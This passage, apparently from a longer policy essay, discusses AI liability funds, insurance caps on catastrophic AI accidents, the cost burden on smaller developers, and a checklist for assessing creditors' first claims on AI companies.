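Some accidents would cause more damage than any developer, lender or insurer could pay for. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, propose a guarantee scheme, funded at least partly by the AI industry, for people whose claims would probably fail in court because nobody could have foreseen the harm. The scheme would help victims, but it would not make developers more careful if they all paid at the same rate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds this fault in the US oil-spill fund, where careful and careless companies pay the same tax per barrel.

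US law limits the nuclear industry's liability for an accident to the insurance available to it, now roughly $16 billion. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that this limits what the industry pays but not the damage. Damage from an AI accident could also exceed the available insurance. The insurance paper estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, which is 4% of the $500 billion accident in the earlier example.

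Even that much insurance would not have made the precaution in that example worthwhile for the insurer and the owners. It cost $1 billion and cut the chance of the accident by 2 percentage points. An insurer with $20 billion at stake would save $400 million on average, and the owners would save another $400 million. Their combined saving of $800 million is less than the cost, so they would still refuse, although society would gain $10 billion. For harm on that scale, a government has to require the precaution or forbid the release, though reserves and insurance can help pay for compliance.

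### The burden on smaller developers

Almost all of these terms are easier for a rich company to meet. If a $2 billion insurance policy cost 10% of the amount covered, the premium would be $200 million a year. That is about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a developer that earns $1 billion. More expensive credit would also hurt the smaller developer more, since Anthropic can sell shares instead.

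*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds a similar tension in its model of everyday AI errors. A legal minimum raises safety investment, but a strict one lowers profits and may drive the AI provider out of the market. If only two or three developers survived, they might also find it easier to resist the regulator.

Exempting small companies would be a mistake if their models were as dangerous as large companies' models. The duty should depend on what tests show a model can do, so that a start-up with a harmless product owes little. A small developer with a dangerous model could join the mutual and pay according to its scale of use, as the insurance paper suggests. Some would still have to stop, as some small Texas oil producers did when the state required bonds. That would be a loss only if they could have paid for the harm they risked.

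### A checklist for judging a first claim

1. **Name the debtor.** Find out which company owes the money, which one owns the chips and models, and who has guaranteed payment.
2. **Define "first".** Establish whether the claimant is paid first each month, ranks first in a bankruptcy or gets first use of the computers.
3. **Run three cases.** Work out who is paid in a normal year, in a year with 20% less revenue and in a bankruptcy.
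4. **Find what is left for safety.** Count savings and available credit, and check compute separately from cash.
5. **Check the incentives.** Ask who gains from safety work, who pays for it, and whether the claimant loses anything if strangers are hurt.
6. **Find the protection.** Look for a reserve, a spending minimum or a legal duty, and for someone outside the company who can enforce it.
7. **Try to get round it.** Test the terms against relabelled work, leased chips, waivers and subsidiaries with few assets.
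8. **Compare the alternative.** Ask what the developer would do without the claimant's money, and whether a smaller or later claim would raise enough.
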